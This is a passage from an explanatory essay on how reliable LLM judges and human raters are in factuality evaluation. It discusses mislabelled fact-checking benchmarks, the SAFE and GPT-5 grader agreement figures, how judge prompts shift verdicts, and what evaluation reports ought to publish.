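Adding more LLM judges may not help, because language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items from an inference benchmark. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The models may share a mistake on these items,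 or the human labels may be wrong, and someone has to read the items to find out.

### Doubtful labels in fact-checking benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used disagreements between models and labels to look for faulty labels. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a model can tell if a document supports a statement. An automated filter had already removed statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. They then searched in three steps:

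1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. The team kept the 40% of examples on which at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label.
2. Automated judges assessed whether the explanations were complete, coherent and sound. Only 344 examples passed all three checks.
3. Two members of the team examined each of these and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

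Where neither reviewer saw anything debatable, an example counted as mislabelled if both found the reasoning correct, and as a model error if both found it incorrect. All other examples counted as ambiguous. The reviewers' answers initially matched on only 52.4% of the examples, so the team rechecked many of the mismatches for slips. The final count was 117 mislabelled examples (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) and 68 model errors.

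The most common cause of ambiguity, in 38% of cases, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. Another 30% involved vague wording or wording with several meanings, and the drug sentence would probably belong in this group. In 20%, the answer depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Another 10% involved precision and rounding.

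Seo and colleagues warn that the combined figure of about 16% doesn't apply to the full benchmarks. Their filter had already discarded roughly 42% of the statements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, which would lower the figure. The review also covered only examples where a model's verdict differed from the label, so nobody would have reviewed the drug sentence if the original rater and all four models had accepted it.

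The next table shows the five leading models' scores before and after the team corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones. The scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported statements.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected set | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
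| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth. The half-point gap between fourth and fifth is too small to mean much with 1,590 examples. The change relative to o1 is more convincing, since o1 went from 0.7 points behind MiniCheck to 4.2 points ahead.

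o1's score of 9.4 in the last column means that it contradicted nearly all the original labels, since random guessing would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. But their selection method could produce such low scores by itself, because an ambiguous example entered this group only if a language model had argued persuasively against its label. Removing the group would therefore help models that resemble the four used in the search. The team left those four out of the ranking, but two of them came from OpenAI, which also made o1. The corrected labels are probably better than the originals, since two people confirmed each change. But removing the ambiguous examples doesn't show that MiniCheck judged them badly.

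In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) dealt with unreliable labels by changing the sentences to be labelled. They examined cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with the labels in the AggreFact benchmark and found that over 7% of samples were mislabelled. They then built a new benchmark by making small edits to summaries they had already verified, and estimated agreement between raters at about 0.9. This approach makes the labels easier to reproduce, but it makes the benchmark less informative about how a judge handles sentences that are hard to interpret.

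### Who settled the disputes over SAFE

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported that a judge could be more accurate than the human raters they compared it with. The judge, a system called SAFE, split answers into individual facts and checked each one with Google Search. According to The Decoder, SAFE's labels matched human labels from an earlier dataset on 72% of 16,011 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times and the raters 19 times.

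If that sample was typical and both sides were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the raters about 77%. These are upper limits, because SAFE and a rater could agree on a wrong answer.

The figures depend on who decided the 100 disputed cases. Neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat reports who that was, what evidence they consulted or whether they knew which label came from SAFE. Someone who has just read SAFE's argument and search results may adopt its reading of the claim. VentureBeat quotes a different objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

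Raters' labels depend on their instructions as well as their skill. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three trained students with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies written by language models. SAFE matched the students' majority label on 84.5% of the facts, and FActScore, which relied on a single Wikipedia page, matched it on 70.0%. The raters in the original FActScore study could use only preset Wikipedia pages. If a true fact is missing from the page, such a rater should mark it "unsupported", while a judge that searches the web should accept it, so they can disagree even when both follow their instructions. The rise in SAFE's agreement from 72% with the original raters to 84.5% with the students doesn't measure this effect, because the two comparisons used different facts and different people.

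Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 50 facts on which their raters had disagreed, and attributed only 24% of the disagreements to error. Most of the rest came from ambiguity or from differences in interpretation or strictness. For example, raters disagreed about "City of Men is a TV series" because a film has the same title, and about whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" because their sources said only that he defended it against external threats. Settling such a disagreement requires choosing one reading, which makes raters who chose the other look wrong.

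### Factuality graders in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the company's tests of the model, describes a grader that extracted claims from ChatGPT's answers and looked for errors. The grader was a language model with web access. Human raters independently checked the extracted claims and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After "manual inspection" of the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than people did. The card doesn't give the number of claims, the raters' instructions or the identity of the people who inspected the disagreements. Because the raters judged claims that the grader had already extracted, the 75% doesn't show whether those claims captured what ChatGPT's answers said.

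OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, shows the grader's results.

| Model | Claims with an error |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% |

These figures are hard to relate to the 75% agreement, because its meaning depends on how the claims were sampled and what counted as disagreement. Suppose the raters checked a random sample in which the grader flagged 10% of claims, about the average for the four models. Even if the raters accepted every claim the grader flagged, that would explain only 10 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. The other 15 points would have to be claims that the raters flagged and the grader accepted. The raters would then have flagged more claims than the grader did, and the inspectors must have decided that many of those flags were wrong. Alternatively,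 OpenAI may have used a sample with many more flagged claims, or counted a difference between "minor" and "major" errors as disagreement.

Random grading errors probably don't explain the fall from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, because such errors usually shrink the measured difference between models. But part of the fall could come from style, if gpt-5-thinking hedges more and the grader accepts hedged claims more readily.

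OpenAI doesn't publish this grader's prompt in the card, but it publishes the prompts for a separate o3-based grader that it used on public test questions. In the first prompt, OpenAI instructs o3 to list relevant factual claims, leave out fiction and rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. In the second, it instructs o3 to mark each claim "true", "false" or "unsure", with "unsure" for cases such as ambiguous claims. If the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the original response, the claim doesn't count as an error.

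Under that rule, the drug sentence would probably pass. If o3 rewrote it as "The drug made some patients improve", the trial's results would count against the rewritten claim. They wouldn't contradict the original wording, "improved after taking the drug", so the grader should record no error. The rule keeps rewriting mistakes from counting against a model, but it also lets misleading suggestions pass. A hospital that wanted to catch such suggestions would need a different rule, and it can know this only because OpenAI published the prompt.

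For a later addendum about GPT-5 and sensitive conversations, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. A grader has less to interpret in a short answer, but its grades on short answers are weaker evidence of how it would read a longer summary.

### Moving the choice of reading into the prompt

An automated judge doesn't get tired and can apply one instruction to every output, but someone still has to decide how the outputs should be read, and human labels often shape the prompt to fit that decision. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the research team labelled 540 outputs and revised the judge's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to those labels. They also tested judges on 108 other outputs they had labelled. As with MASK, good agreement on those would show only that the judge can apply the team's standard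 to new cases.

A prompt can also favour one reading of a statement without stating it. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to their models' prompts, GPT-4o's score on clear cases rose from 83.3 to 87.3. The examples also made GPT-4o and o1 much stricter on statements with ambiguous wording, which have no agreed answer. The share of these statements called supported fell from 83% to 57% for GPT-4o and from 81% to 55% for o1. An evaluator who checked only the score on clear cases would miss this change.

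A prompt can also have the opposite effect from the one its writer expects. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers asked models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correctly marked error, and the models marked more errors. The example may have influenced the models more than the request did, but the researchers changed both at once, so the two effects can't be separated.

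Judges also use what they already know. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested them on summaries with added facts. One summary of an article about an arrest in Belfast added that Belfast is a city in the United Kingdom, which is true but not in the article. Qi and colleagues found that models' own knowledge biased their labels, particularly for true additions like this. Similarly, a judge that has learned from other trials that the drug works might accept the causal reading of the drug sentence, even though this report gives no evidence for it.

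A clear advantage of an automated judge is that an evaluator can cheaply have it relabel everything under a second instruction. To check whether the judge follows each instruction, she needs people to apply the same ones. *Tiny Moves* (2026) did this for a single instruction by giving the raters the same prompt as the judge. An evaluator could do the same with a literal and a broad instruction. If the raters' share of "unsupported" labels rises from 12% to 20% under the broad instruction and the judge's share stays at 12%, the judge isn't following that instruction, even if it matches the raters well on the literal one. If both shares rise to 20%, she should still check that the judge and the raters changed their labels on the same outputs.

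### What to publish

An evaluation report should include the full instructions for raters and judges, including the questions, definitions, examples and answer options. It should also state what the raters could see and which sources they could consult. For a model judge, it should give the exact prompt and model version. If someone settled disagreements, the report should say who it was, what instructions they followed, and whether they knew where each label came from.

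Readers also need to know which interpretation raters were told to use. A short list of test sentences with their intended labels would show this better than a general definition. The list could include "Everyone improved", "Pain scores fell by 20 points" when the actual fall was 19.6, and the drug sentence.

The data should include each rater's original label, under an anonymous identifier, along with any final label. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both raters had flagged it. With the separate labels, another researcher could work out how the results would change if one flag were enough. Separate labels also allow a fairer comparison between judges and people, because a judge's agreement with raters is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of whether responses broke particular rules, the judge agreed with individual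 raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and raters agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

Finally, the report should give results under a second reasonable wording of the rater instructions. For example, an evaluator who has two models summarise the same trials could measure their unsupported claims under both wordings.

| | Literal instruction | Broad instruction |
|---|---|---|
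| Model A | 5% | 14% |
| Model B | 8% | 10% |

Model A is less likely to state something unsupported, but model B is less likely to leave readers with an unsupported belief. A reader who saw only one column would think one model was clearly better. If relabelling every output costs too much, the evaluator can relabel a random sample from each model. She should also have new raters label that sample under the original instruction, as a control. If the models rank in the same order under both instructions, readers can rely on the ranking even if they would have chosen the other reading.
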